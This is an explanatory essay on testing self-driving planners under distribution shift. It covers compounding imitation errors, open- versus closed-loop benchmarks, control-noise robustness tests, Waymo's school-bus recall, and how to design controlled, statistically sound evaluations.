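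Fail2Drive measures distribution shift only while its scenes are new to the system under test. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROSE-Drive*, combined existing planners with hand-built driving skills, such as passing an obstacle, and used coding agents to study recorded runs and revise those skills. SimLingo alone succeeded on 67.2% of Fail2Drive routes, averaged over ordinary and altered ones. It reached 80.0% with skills developed on other benchmarks, a fair test on unfamiliar scenes, and 92.0% after the researchers revised the skills using Fail2Drive routes. They didn't retrain the neural networks, but the revised skills had still benefited from the test scenes.

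Huang and colleagues kept some Fail2Drive routes out of the revision. On these routes, their final system raised the driving score of another planner, AutoMoT, from 79.5 to 91.8. But the routes come from the same benchmark as those used for revision, so the result is closer to a measure of out-of-sample performance than of performance under a new shift.

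## Shift that the planner causes by its own errors

State-distribution shift, which a planner causes by its own errors, can put it in unfamiliar situations even on an ordinary street.

### Why recorded scenes don't reveal it

Every scene in an open-loop test starts on the human driver's path, so the test never shows whether a planner that ended up 10 centimetres too far left would correct the error or drift another 30 centimetres. Holding out a city or the riskiest scenes doesn't help, because it only changes which human drives the test uses.

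*An Invitation to Imitation* (Bagnell, 2015) describes a program that learned to steer in a racing video game by copying a person. Its error on held-out images was close to its training error, but when it drove, it fell off the track three or four times a lap. More recordings of the person's driving didn't solve the problem.

### How errors can grow with the square of the number of steps

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved a limit on how much worse an imitator can perform than the expert it copies. Suppose a drive has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 (no problem) and 1 (complete failure). Let ε be the planner's error rate, the share of steps at which it would choose a different action from the expert in situations that the expert reaches. An open-loop test on held-out data estimates this kind of error.

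The argument has four steps:

1. Until its first mistake, the planner makes the same choices as the expert, so it reaches the same situations at the same cost.
2. Let ε(t) be the planner's error rate at step t in the expert's situations. The chance that its first mistake comes at step t is at most ε(t).
3. After that mistake, the car may be somewhere the training data don't cover. In the worst case every remaining step costs 1, which adds at most T.
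4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T × (ε(1) + ε(2) + … + ε(T)). The average of these error rates is ε, so the bound is T × Tε = T²ε.

For an error rate ε of 0.1% over T = 100 steps, the bound is T²ε = 100² × 0.001 = 10 failed steps per drive. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected number would be Tε = 0.1. Two planners with the same held-out error rate could therefore differ by a factor of 100 in failed steps per drive. Doubling the drive to 200 steps doubles the lower figure to 0.2 but quadruples the bound to 40.

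A planner could reach the bound of 10 by making all its mistakes at the start. If it made a mistake on the first step in 10% of drives and never recovered, those drives would fail for all 100 steps, which averages to 10 failed steps per drive. If the mistakes were spread evenly over the drive, they would come about halfway through on average, so the average would be about 5.

Real cars often recover from mistakes, so the bound is pessimistic. Bagnell suggests reading T as the number of steps over which a mistake can keep causing harm, instead of the length of the whole drive.

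Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that quadratic growth isn't inevitable either. Suppose the imitator uses one model for every step and trains it to give high probability to the expert's actions, as *Robust imitative planning* does. If the model can represent the expert exactly, and the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the extra cost after a given number of demonstrations grows only in proportion to T. But human drivers don't all respond to a scene in the same way, and Foster and colleagues proved that quadratic growth can be unavoidable when experts vary. Their result also concerns how many demonstrations a planner needs. If an evaluator knows only the held-out error rate, the quadratic bound is still the best general guarantee.

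### Training on the planner's own mistakes

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, presented a training method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Developers train a planner on expert driving, then let it drive and record the situations it reaches. The expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken. The developers add these labelled situations to the training data, retrain the planner on the combined data and repeat.

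The planner therefore learns what to do after its own mistakes. Ignoring a small constant, its extra cost is now at most uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations the planner itself reaches and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert drives from then on. If the expert can always recover at a cost of 3 or less, an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps gives a bound of 0.3 instead of 10. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the drive, u is as large as T and the advantage disappears. In the racing game, DAgger reduced falls per lap to nearly zero with the same number of labelled examples.

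nuPlan and nuScenes can't supply the expert that DAgger needs. They contain what a driver did from the positions the driver was in, and nobody can go back and ask what that driver would have done from half a metre to the left. In a simulator, a program can act as the expert, as CARLA's autopilot did for AdaRIP.

Arasteh, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Learning on Failures*, used a planner's mistakes to improve it without an expert. They ran an imitation planner in replayed CARLA recordings and collected the situations in which it failed. Because they knew how the other vehicles would move, a program could check which possible paths avoided collisions and broke no rules. They then trained the planner to prefer those paths.

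Training the planner on new situations that it had caused raised its success rate on Bench2Drive from 48.7% to 72.3%. Training with the same objective on only the expert's situations gave 49.2%, so the improvement came from the new situations. They may have helped partly because they were hard, not only because the planner had caused them.

### When a low error goes with bad driving

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 camera-based models in CARLA's Town 1. They compared each model's steering error on recorded drives with its success rate when it controlled the car. They took both measurements in Town 2 in new weather, so the new town alone can't explain why the measurements disagreed.

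Among the half of the planners with the lowest steering error, the correlation between error and success was only 0.39 in strength. It rose to 0.54 when the recordings included drives with disturbed steering, and to 0.77 with images from two side-facing cameras. An open-loop test is evidently more useful when it includes views a car might have after leaving the expert's path.

Two of the models had similar average steering errors, but one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. The model that crashed made a large, brief error in a turn, which hardly affected its average. Codevilla and colleagues also expected a steady bias to do more harm than random errors, because random errors make the car wobble around its lane while a bias eventually takes it off the road. But adding up each model's errors over successive steps didn't predict success better than the ordinary absolute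 error.

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Daniel Dauner and colleagues found an even worse mismatch between open-loop and closed-loop scores in nuPlan. Their rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, scored 93 in closed-loop tests with replayed traffic but 42 in open-loop tests. PDM-Open, a small network that receives only the lane's centre line and the car's own motion, scored 50 in closed-loop tests and 86 in open-loop tests. The rank correlation between the two scores, calculated from the published table, is about −0.9 across the six planners that were purely rule-based or purely learned.

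Compounding errors explain only part of the mismatch between open-loop scores and closed-loop driving. In one scene, PDM-Open started in the human driver's lane, but its small errors built up until it left the road, which is a case of state-distribution shift. IDM, a simpler rule-based planner, chose a different lane and stayed safely in it, but got a low open-loop score because open-loop scoring penalises any departure from what the human did.

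The researchers also built a hybrid that scored 93 in closed-loop and 84 in open-loop tests. It followed PDM-Closed for the first two seconds of each plan and used a learned correction after that. nuPlan's controller uses only those first two seconds, so the correction raised the open-loop score without changing how the car drove.

### Scoring the consequences of a plan

NAVSIM scores the simulated results of a plan instead of its distance from the human driver's path. *NAVSIM* (2024) reported that this score matched closed-loop results better than nuPlan's open-loop score did. But the planner still can't replan during the simulation, so *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* classes NAVSIM's first version as open-loop.

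*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published scores on NAVSIM and the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive. For the eight methods with complete results, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90. For the seven methods with path errors, the paper reports a correlation of −0.36 between path error and driving score, but its table gives −0.14. With only seven methods, neither of these two correlations shows a reliable relationship.

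The two benchmarks ranked some strong planners differently, despite the high correlation of 0.90. SafeDrive had the best collision score of the eight methods and came third on NAVSIM, but only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, which conflicts with their statement that the Bench2Drive protocol they used reports slow driving separately from the driving score. The benchmarks also use different images, road layouts and traffic, so a change in rank need not come from compounding errors.

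*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test of recovery that NAVSIM's second version adds. The planner first plans from a real recorded moment, and a simulator carries out the plan for four seconds. The planner then plans again from several artificial views, which the researchers rendered in advance from positions around the human driver's endpoint. These positions are spaced half a metre apart sideways, up to 2 metres to either side, and 5 metres apart along the road.

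Views near the planner's endpoint count most. A view at distance d from it gets a weight of exp(−d² / 2σ²), with σ² = 0.1 by default. The weighted average of the second-stage scores is then multiplied by the first-stage score. If d is in metres, a view half a metre away has 29% of the weight of one at the endpoint, and a view a metre away has under 1%. But the weights are rescaled to add up to 1, so the nearest view can dominate even when it is 2 metres away, and the planner's second-stage score then comes mostly from a position it wouldn't have reached.

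For 83 planners in nuPlan, the two-stage score correlated at 0.89 with the closed-loop score, compared with 0.83 for a one-stage version. Distance errors had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score. Most of the improvement over distance errors therefore came from scoring a plan's consequences, and the second stage added less. Cao and colleagues excluded starting positions that were already off the road or in a collision, and the planner replans only once. The test can therefore show whether a planner recovers from a moderate displacement, but not whether its errors would build up over a long drive.

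These comparisons all use simulators. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes it as still unclear whether offline tests adequately reflect driving on real roads.

### Adding noise to the controls

The drift half of *Shift & Drift* disturbs the car during a closed-loop run to test how the planner recovers. At each step, the simulator adds random noise to the acceleration and steering rate that the planner's controller commands. Canevaro and colleagues used two kinds of noise.

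Independent noise is a fresh draw from a normal distribution at every step:

applied command = intended command + e(k), where e(k) has mean 0 and standard deviation σ

Correlated noise carries over from one step to the next. It follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a standard model of a random disturbance that gradually returns to zero:

applied command = intended command + x(k)

x(k+1) = x(k) − θ · x(k) · Δt + σ · √Δt · z(k)

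Here Δt is the length of a step in seconds, z(k) is a standard normal draw, and θ is 2 per second, so a disturbance typically lasts about half a second.

Both kinds of noise had three strengths, with σ set to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 radians per second for the steering rate and 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 metres per second squared for acceleration. Each result is the average of three runs with different random seeds. The table gives closed-loop scores with replayed traffic under the strongest noise.

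| Planner | Val14, no noise | Val14, independent | Val14, correlated | New cities, no noise | New cities, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | 93.9 | 88.4 | 87.1 | 72.6 | 68.6 |
| PDM-Closed | 92.8 | 76.5 | 70.5 | 48.1 | 40.9 |
| PLUTO | 92.9 | 67.9 | 63.4 | 36.7 | 29.8 |
| Diffusion Planner | 89.9 | 63.4 | 52.9 | 37.5 | 30.0 |
| PlanTF | 84.3 | 52.0 | 42.7 | 34.0 | 23.1 |

On Val14, Diffusion Planner lost 37 points under the strongest correlated noise, while CaRL lost 7. Diffusion Planner lost nearly 6 points even under the weakest correlated noise. In one run with strong correlated noise, it drifted for several seconds and then crossed into oncoming traffic, while CaRL stayed near the centre of its lane.

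Like a planner trained with DAgger, CaRL had learned from situations that it caused itself. The imitation planners had also trained on artificially displaced positions, but this evidently didn't prepare them for a persistent disturbance.

### Why correlated noise does more harm

Independent errors tend to cancel, because a push to the left at one step is as likely as not to be followed by a push to the right, and the planner can correct what remains. Correlated errors push the same way for several steps, so the car has moved further off course by the time the planner responds.

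Correlated and independent noise with the same σ differ in severity, and the formulas allow a rough estimate of the difference. At nuPlan's standard rate of ten steps per second, the correlated noise at any one step is typically about half as large as the independent noise. But over five seconds with no correction, the strongest correlated noise would typically turn the wheels about 18 degrees away from the intended angle, compared with 12 degrees for the strongest independent noise.

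The results are also somewhat uncertain because they come from three seeds. At the strongest noise level, Diffusion Planner scored 10 points lower with correlated noise than with independent noise. Its scores had a standard deviation of about 7.5 points for each kind, so the gap could be partly luck. But all five planners scored lower with correlated noise at that level, although CaRL's difference was too small to mean much.

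### Noise in new cities

Noise lowered the scores further in the new cities, where four of the five planners had already lost more than 44 points without it. The strongest correlated noise lowered scores by between 7 and 42 points on Val14, but only by between 4 and 11 in the new cities. It also removed a smaller share of each planner's score, such as 20% of Diffusion Planner's instead of 41%. The combined effect was therefore smaller than the sum of the separate effects, although Canevaro and colleagues say that noise compounds the problem of new cities "non-additively", which might suggest the opposite.

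This doesn't mean that planners recover better in unfamiliar places, because many runs in the new cities already scored zero when the car hardly moved, and noise can't lower a score of zero. The scoring rules there are also looser, so a car can drift further off the road before it loses points. A fairer comparison would use the same thresholds for both sets and add noise only in scenes that the planner had passed without it.

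### What the noise stands for

Canevaro and colleagues describe the noise as a stand-in for imperfect execution, such as that caused by misaligned wheels or crosswinds, rather than a copy of any particular car's faults. Nobody measured the three noise strengths on real hardware. Engineers therefore can't use a drop of 37 points to estimate how often a real car would drift out of its lane, but they can use it to compare planners under the same disturbance.

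The noise also forces the car off course, so it tests how well the planner recovers but gives little evidence of how often the planner's own errors would take the car off course. A planner that recovers badly might almost never need to recover.

The learned planners probably lost some points because the noise makes driving harder, rather than because it took them outside their training data. The rule-based PDM-Closed learned nothing from recordings, so no position can be outside its training data, but it still lost 22 points on Val14 under the strongest correlated noise.

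### Road users missing from the recordings

Closed-loop tests built from recordings can also miss road users, because a recording contains only those that the recording car's sensors detected. Suppose a lorry ahead of that car hid a cyclist throughout the recording. If the planner drifts out and overtakes the lorry, the simulator may show an empty road where the cyclist was, and the planner gets a full score for a manoeuvre that would have caused a crash. Canevaro and colleagues point out that missing road users can make planners look safer than they are.

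The problem grows with distance from the recorded path, so it matters most when noise or the planner's own errors push the car off course. The drone recordings from the new cities largely avoid it, but Val14 and the artificial views in NAVSIM's second version don't. The scenes in those views were each reconstructed from a single drive, so there is no direct record of anything that stayed hidden from the car throughout that drive.

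Replayed traffic can also become unrealistic once the planner deviates from the recorded drive. In one CARLA scenario, a parked car pulls out when the planner's car reaches a certain point. In a replay, it pulls out at the recorded moment, wherever the planner's car is. Arasteh and colleagues therefore cut their recordings into 12-second scenes to give the planner less time to deviate. This keeps the traffic more realistic but gives errors less time to compound.

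### Recovery and unfamiliar roads are separate problems

A planner can cope much worse with one kind of shift than with the other. Among the five planners in *Shift & Drift*, PLUTO lost the most points in the new cities, but PlanTF and Diffusion Planner lost more points than PLUTO under correlated noise on Val14. A closed-loop test on familiar scenes lets a planner's errors accumulate, but it can't show how the planner handles a kind of junction missing from those scenes. An open-loop test in a new city can include unfamiliar junctions, but it doesn't let errors accumulate.

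One of the 2018 CARLA models, for example, was trained with a single camera and no disturbed driving. It succeeded in 21 of 25 closed-loop trials (84%) in its training town, but in 1 of 25 (4%) in Town 2 with new weather.

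## How to design a test of distribution shift

Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge that testing cannot cover every rare situation. An evaluator therefore has to choose which changes to test, and reports of robotaxi mistakes on public roads are a good place to start.

### Choosing the shift from incidents on the road

In the US, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into Waymo's robotaxis. One of them had stopped beside such a bus and then driven around the front of it while students were getting off, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*

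By early December 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year in which Waymo's self-driving cars passed stopped school buses. In one of them, the car passed the bus while a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). The district asked Waymo to stop operating during the hours when buses pick up and drop off students, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Waymo recalled the software that month.

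Waymo's explanations can help people design tests. The company said that in the first case, the car had approached from an angle at which the bus's lights and stop sign weren't visible. Waymo's recall filing, quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, described a different problem. Waymo had programmed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. After a car stopped for a bus, its software could treat the car as being in the bus's way and make it drive on.

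A test of this behaviour should therefore vary the angle of approach and whether the waiting car seems to be blocking the bus. It should also run long enough to show whether the car stays stopped, because the cars often stopped correctly and then moved off too soon. NAVSIM simulates only four seconds of driving, so a planner could pass the test by stopping for the bus, even if it would move off too soon after the simulation ends.

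These incidents don't show that school buses were new to Waymo's software. The recall filing describes a conflict between two aims, which could occur however many school buses were in the training data. Evaluators can use field reports to choose which situation to test, but they need a controlled comparison to find out whether unfamiliarity is the cause.

They are also a poor measure of whether a repair has worked. Waymo's chief safety officer told KSAT that updates completed by 17 November had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. In 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had fixed the problem, because most of the known incidents had happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no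 citations since March 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board is also investigating, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

To judge the update, we would need the number of violations before and after it, and the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus in each period. The cars could have improved even if most incidents came after the update, because they may have driven more in that period and school districts had started watching for violations.

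### What a good safety record covers

Waymo reports that, in the cities where it operates, its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. According to NPR, independent analyses support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. The sample is very large, since Waymo had passed 100 million miles by July 2025.

Waymo's American driving record is an out-of-sample result only for the places, times and conditions in which the cars drove. Another 100 million miles in the same cities would make the estimate more precise for that mix of driving. They would be much less useful for predicting how the cars will perform in Tokyo and London, where Waymo plans to launch and traffic keeps left. Some skills, such as braking for a pedestrian, should carry over, but the American record can't show how well a car turns across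 oncoming traffic when driving on the left.

The injury record can also miss problems within the operating area. Waymo said that the school-bus violations had caused no injuries, so its injury statistics don't include them, even though illegally passing a stopped school bus puts children at risk.

Software updates further limit what the driving record can show. The recall covers software from the 20 August 2025 release up to the 5 November release. Waymo drove its first 100 million miles on earlier versions, so those miles couldn't have revealed a fault introduced in the August release.

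### Controlling the training data and the scene

Once evaluators have chosen a situation, they need to know whether the planner trained on it. For school buses, they would search the training data for recordings of stopped buses with flashing lights, remove those recordings and retrain the planner. Evaluators who can't retrain the planner can use objects or scenes made specially for the test, as Gerstenecker and colleagues did, provided the developers agree not to train on them. Without either step, a low score might come from a situation that the planner trained on many times and still handled badly.

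The evaluator then has to specify what changes and keep everything else the same. To test Waymo's second explanation, for example, we could simulate a stopped bus on a wide street and then add a row of parked cars, so that the waiting car is in the bus's way. The street, the bus and its lights would stay the same, and the right response in both scenes would be to wait.

The ordinary scene must also have a bus in it. Otherwise the comparison would have the same weakness as the blocked-road tests in *Fail2Drive*, which pair each blocked road with an empty one.

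Changing one thing at a time helps to identify a cause, but real streets often combine several changes. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten datasets with shifts that occur in real use, including versions of the tissue, satellite and wildlife-camera data discussed earlier. In the satellite data, a model's accuracy differed between regions of the world only when the test images also came from later years than the training images. Testing the regions and the years separately would have missed this. In a set of product reviews, however, moving to new reviewers barely changed the gap between groups.

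After testing the parked cars and the awkward angle separately, an evaluator should test them together. The separate tests can show why a planner fails, while the combined test gives a better idea of how it would perform on a street with both.

### Separating difficulty from novelty

As the re-splits and the tests in new cities showed, a score can drop because the scenes are harder as well as because they are unfamiliar. Koh and colleagues give the example of a model that counts heads of wheat in photographs of fields. If it trains in Europe and does badly in North America, the plants there might grow closer together, which would make them hard for any model to count, wherever it was trained.

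Their solution is to keep the test scenes fixed and change the training data, as in the weather-forecasting control in *Shifts*. They train a second model on a mixture of the original data and data from the new conditions, then score both models on the same test set. To keep the amount of training data about equal, they replace some of the original examples instead of adding to them. They considered training the second model entirely on the new conditions, but rarely had enough data for that.

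An evaluator can test how a planner handles roundabouts in the same way. Suppose the evaluator trains two planners of the same design on equal amounts of data. The first planner's training data contains no roundabouts. In the second's, roundabout scenes replace some of the ordinary ones. Both planners then drive the same test routes, which include roundabouts that are in neither training set. The scores below are invented.

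| Planner | Other roads | Roundabouts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without roundabouts | 92 | 40 |
| Trained with roundabouts | 91 | 75 |

The planner trained without roundabouts scores 92 on other roads and 40 on roundabouts, a drop of 52 points. The planner trained with roundabouts drops from 91 to 75, so about 16 of the 52 points reflect difficulty. Another 35 points reflect novelty, which is the difference between the two planners' scores on the same roundabouts. The remaining point is the difference between their scores on other roads, where the second planner does slightly worse because it trained on fewer ordinary scenes.

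An evaluator who saw only the top row of the table would have attributed 52 points to unfamiliarity, about one and a half times its real effect. Developers could recover most of the 35 points that are due to unfamiliarity by adding roundabouts to the training data, but recovering the other 16 would probably take a better planner or much more training.

The number of points attributed to novelty depends partly on how much roundabout data the second planner is trained on. If more data raised its score from 75 to 80, novelty would account for 40 points instead of 35. Koh and colleagues point out that a model trained on a mixture of conditions may do worse in the new conditions than one trained only on them, so the 35 points are better read as a minimum.

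The evaluator should also train each planner several times, because training runs can give different results even with the same data. Koh and colleagues trained at least three copies of each model. At the new hospital in their tissue data, the copies averaged 70.3% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points. With that much spread, a comparison between single copies could be off by several points in either direction.

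This table can look very different with real data. In the wheat data, the model trained on the mixture was 63.3% accurate, and the model trained without the new regions was 49.6% accurate. Both models were tested on the same images, so a difference in test difficulty can't explain the 13.7-point gap.

Koh and colleagues tested models on records of pedestrians stopped by the New York police on suspicion of carrying a weapon. The models predicted whether the person actually had one, and their performance varied widely between racial groups and between locations. Training models specifically on the groups or locations with the worst results didn't shrink the differences, probably because the data for those groups were noisier, perhaps as a result of biased policing. An evaluator who saw only the original gap could easily have mistaken it for the effect of a distribution shift.

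Of the planner tests covered so far, the closest to this design is Wang and colleagues' comparison of a Boston-trained and a Singapore-trained planner on the same Singapore streets. Such a comparison needs only one more set of training runs than a test of the original planner, but outsiders need access to retrain the planner. Waymo could make this comparison for school buses, but nobody else can retrain its software.

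### Checking the scenes and the score

A rule-based expert like the one in *Fail2Drive* can show that a car can physically complete a route. The planner trained on the new situation shows whether a planner of this kind can learn to handle it.

The second check failed when Koh and colleagues tried to predict where certain proteins attach to DNA in different types of cell. Accuracy dropped in cell types that were missing from training, but they couldn't train a model that did well in all the cell types at once, even with data from every one. They left the task out of their benchmark, partly because the models might have been too simple for it. Similarly, if a camera-based planner trained on hundreds of blocked roads still drove into a wall, more varied training data might not fix the problem.

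The evaluator should also check the score, as Canevaro and colleagues did by replaying human drives. If the evaluator then loosens the thresholds, they should loosen them for the familiar scenes too.

For school buses, recorded human driving is a less reliable standard, because people also pass stopped buses illegally. A better check of the scoring is to simulate a car that obeys the law and confirm that it gets full marks. It might lose marks for standing still, since many benchmarks treat a lack of progress as a failure. A planner that crept past the bus could then score higher than one that waited.

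### How many pairs a test needs

Suppose a planner drives 100 routes, each in an ordinary and an altered version, and succeeds only on the ordinary version of 28 routes and only on the altered version of 4. On the other 68 routes, the two results are the same. The success rate therefore falls by (28 − 4) / 100, or 24 percentage points.

To find the margin of error, give each pair a value of 1 if the planner lost its success on the altered route, −1 if it gained one and 0 if nothing changed. The average value is 0.24. The average of the squared values is 0.32, because 32 pairs changed. The standard error of the fall is then:

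√( (0.32 − 0.24²) / 100 ) = 0.051

The standard error is about 5 points, which puts the 95% range for the true fall at roughly 14 to 34 points. The result is hard to explain by luck. If the alteration made no difference, each of the 32 changed pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 28 to 4 would happen about once in 50,000 tests.

Pairing the routes makes the test more precise, because a street that is hard for the planner usually affects both of its runs. If the two sets had used unrelated streets, and the planner had succeeded on 80 ordinary routes and 56 altered ones, the standard error of the difference would have been 6.4 points. The evaluator would have needed about 155 routes of each kind to match the precision of the 100 pairs.

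But the estimates are much less precise when the evaluator divides 100 pairs by type. *Fail2Drive* has 17 classes of new element, with about six pairs in each. With the same pattern of results as above, the standard error for one class would be 0.51 / √6, or 21 points. A measured fall of 24 points would then be compatible with no fall, or with a fall of more than 60 points.

Chance would also produce some large falls. Suppose that none of the 17 alterations had any effect, and that 16% of pairs went from success to failure and 16% the other way. About two of the classes would still show a fall of 33 points or more, and researchers who looked for an explanation would probably find one, even though the falls were due to chance.

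Six pairs can reveal a complete collapse, like the one at the printed walls, but the result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if all six change in the same direction. Measuring the fall in one class to within 10 points would take about 100 pairs, or about 1,700 for all 17 classes.

Repeating the same routes does not replace testing on more streets, as the five roundabouts in CARNOVEL showed. An evaluator who cares mainly about school buses would do better to put all 100 pairs into school-bus scenes, on as many streets as possible.

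### Reporting the level and the gap

Someone deciding whether to use a planner at roundabouts needs its score there, while a researcher testing whether a new training method makes planners more robust also needs the generalization gap. Koh and colleagues ask developers to publish scores for both the original and the shifted conditions, because a better result in new conditions may come from a general improvement that has little to do with the distribution shift.

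The forecasting results in *ControlledShifts* show how misleading one number can be. When Navarro and colleagues withheld the riskiest scenes, the two models below came too close to another road user in these shares of scenes:

| Model | Familiar scenes | Riskiest scenes | Increase in points | Increase in percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | 2.2% | 3.2% | 1.0 | 45% |
| Wayformer | 5.2% | 6.6% | 1.4 | 27% |

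By percentage increase, AutoBot looks less robust than Wayformer. In points, it looks slightly more robust. Its rate in the riskiest scenes was less than half of Wayformer's, which matters more to anyone worried about collisions. (Wayformer's forecasts were more accurate in distance, so AutoBot wasn't better in every way.)

Evaluators should also publish shifts that prove harmless. Koh and colleagues tested models that identified the kinds of object in pictures from BDD100K, a public driving dataset. They found no substantial drop in performance across changes of driver, weather, time or location. Earlier researchers had found drops on the same dataset in harder tasks, such as marking where each object was. A change in the weather can therefore affect one part of a self-driving system much more than another.

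WILDS left out BDD100K because the collection was meant for datasets in which performance fell under distribution shift. That was sensible for helping researchers develop better methods, but it means that the average drop in WILDS isn't a reliable estimate of how much a typical shift lowers performance. The same is true of any driving benchmark built from scenes that its makers expected planners to fail.

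### Planners built on pretrained models

*Fail2Drive* allows pretrained models because nobody can trace everything in their training data. One objection is that if a model's training data covers almost everything, no situation is clearly outside it.

An evaluator can define the shift by the driving examples that the planner trained on, and say so, even if the planner may have seen photographs of the same things. Photographs can help a planner recognise a roundabout or a deer, but they don't show when to yield at the roundabout or how early to brake for the deer. Having seen them would, however, be a serious problem for a test that depended on the planner never having encountered a roundabout in any form.

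Developers can also still compare two planners by starting both from the same pretrained model and including roundabouts in the driving examples of only one. Suppose the planner without those examples now scores 70 on roundabouts instead of 40, and the other still scores 75. The effect of novelty has fallen from 35 points to 5, which gives the developers a good estimate of how much pretraining helped.

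The evaluator can't tell why pretraining helped. The pretraining data may have included many videos of cars at roundabouts, or the model may have learned something more general about giving way. The reason doesn't matter to a company that only wants to drive at roundabouts. Anyone who hopes that the planner will cope equally well with the next unfamiliar junction would have to test it on scenes created after the pretraining data were collected.

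A pretrained model may also have seen the test recordings themselves, especially if they come from a public dataset. Evaluators should be much more suspicious of a score from a model that has seen the recordings than of one from a model that has only seen pictures of deer. WILDS keeps a main leaderboard for methods that use only the supplied training data and a separate one for methods that add other data.

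### When the test becomes training data

A published benchmark tends to get easier even if nobody cheats, because developers read about the failures, adjust their planners and keep the versions that score better. Huang and colleagues had already used *Fail2Drive* routes this way within months of its release. After enough of this, a high score shows only that a planner can handle the particular changes in the benchmark.

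Koh and colleagues try to slow the process by giving developers a separate validation set with a similar kind of shift. In the wildlife data, for example, the training, validation and test photographs come from different cameras. Developers can compare versions of a model on the validation cameras and leave the test cameras for a final score. A planning benchmark could let developers compare versions of a planner on hills and sharp turns and leave roundabouts for the final score.

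Choosing models this way worked at least as well in WILDS as choosing them on familiar data. It may work less well when the validation shift is very different from the test shift, for example when a planner is chosen on hills and tested on roundabouts. Koh and colleagues cite work by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) in which choosing on familiar data worked better, on datasets with fewer and more dissimilar domains.

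Even a careful developer can fit a model too closely to a small test. The tissue data in WILDS has only one test hospital, and Koh and colleagues warn against tuning models to that hospital. *Shift & Drift* carries a similar risk because it has only five locations, so planners could improve in Sindelfingen without improving in other German towns.

Another defence is to keep making new scenes. Gerstenecker and colleagues released tools that let users move or replace objects in CARLA without rewriting the simulator. Benchmark organisers could publish these tools and a description of each kind of shift, but keep the latest scenes private until they had scored the planners. Researchers could then study the old scenes freely, which they can't do when a publisher hides all the answers permanently.

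If the test uses new scenes each year, a planner's score might rise only because the new set is easier. Running a few unchanged planners on both sets would show how much of the difference in scores comes from the scenes. The old set would still be useful for checking that an update hadn't broken something the planner could already do.

Real incidents also become less useful for testing distribution shift once developers have responded to them. Waymo's engineers have worked specifically on school buses since the recall, so further tests with similar buses and streets mostly show whether the fix works. To test a new shift, an evaluator would need newer incident reports or a place where Waymo hasn't yet driven.
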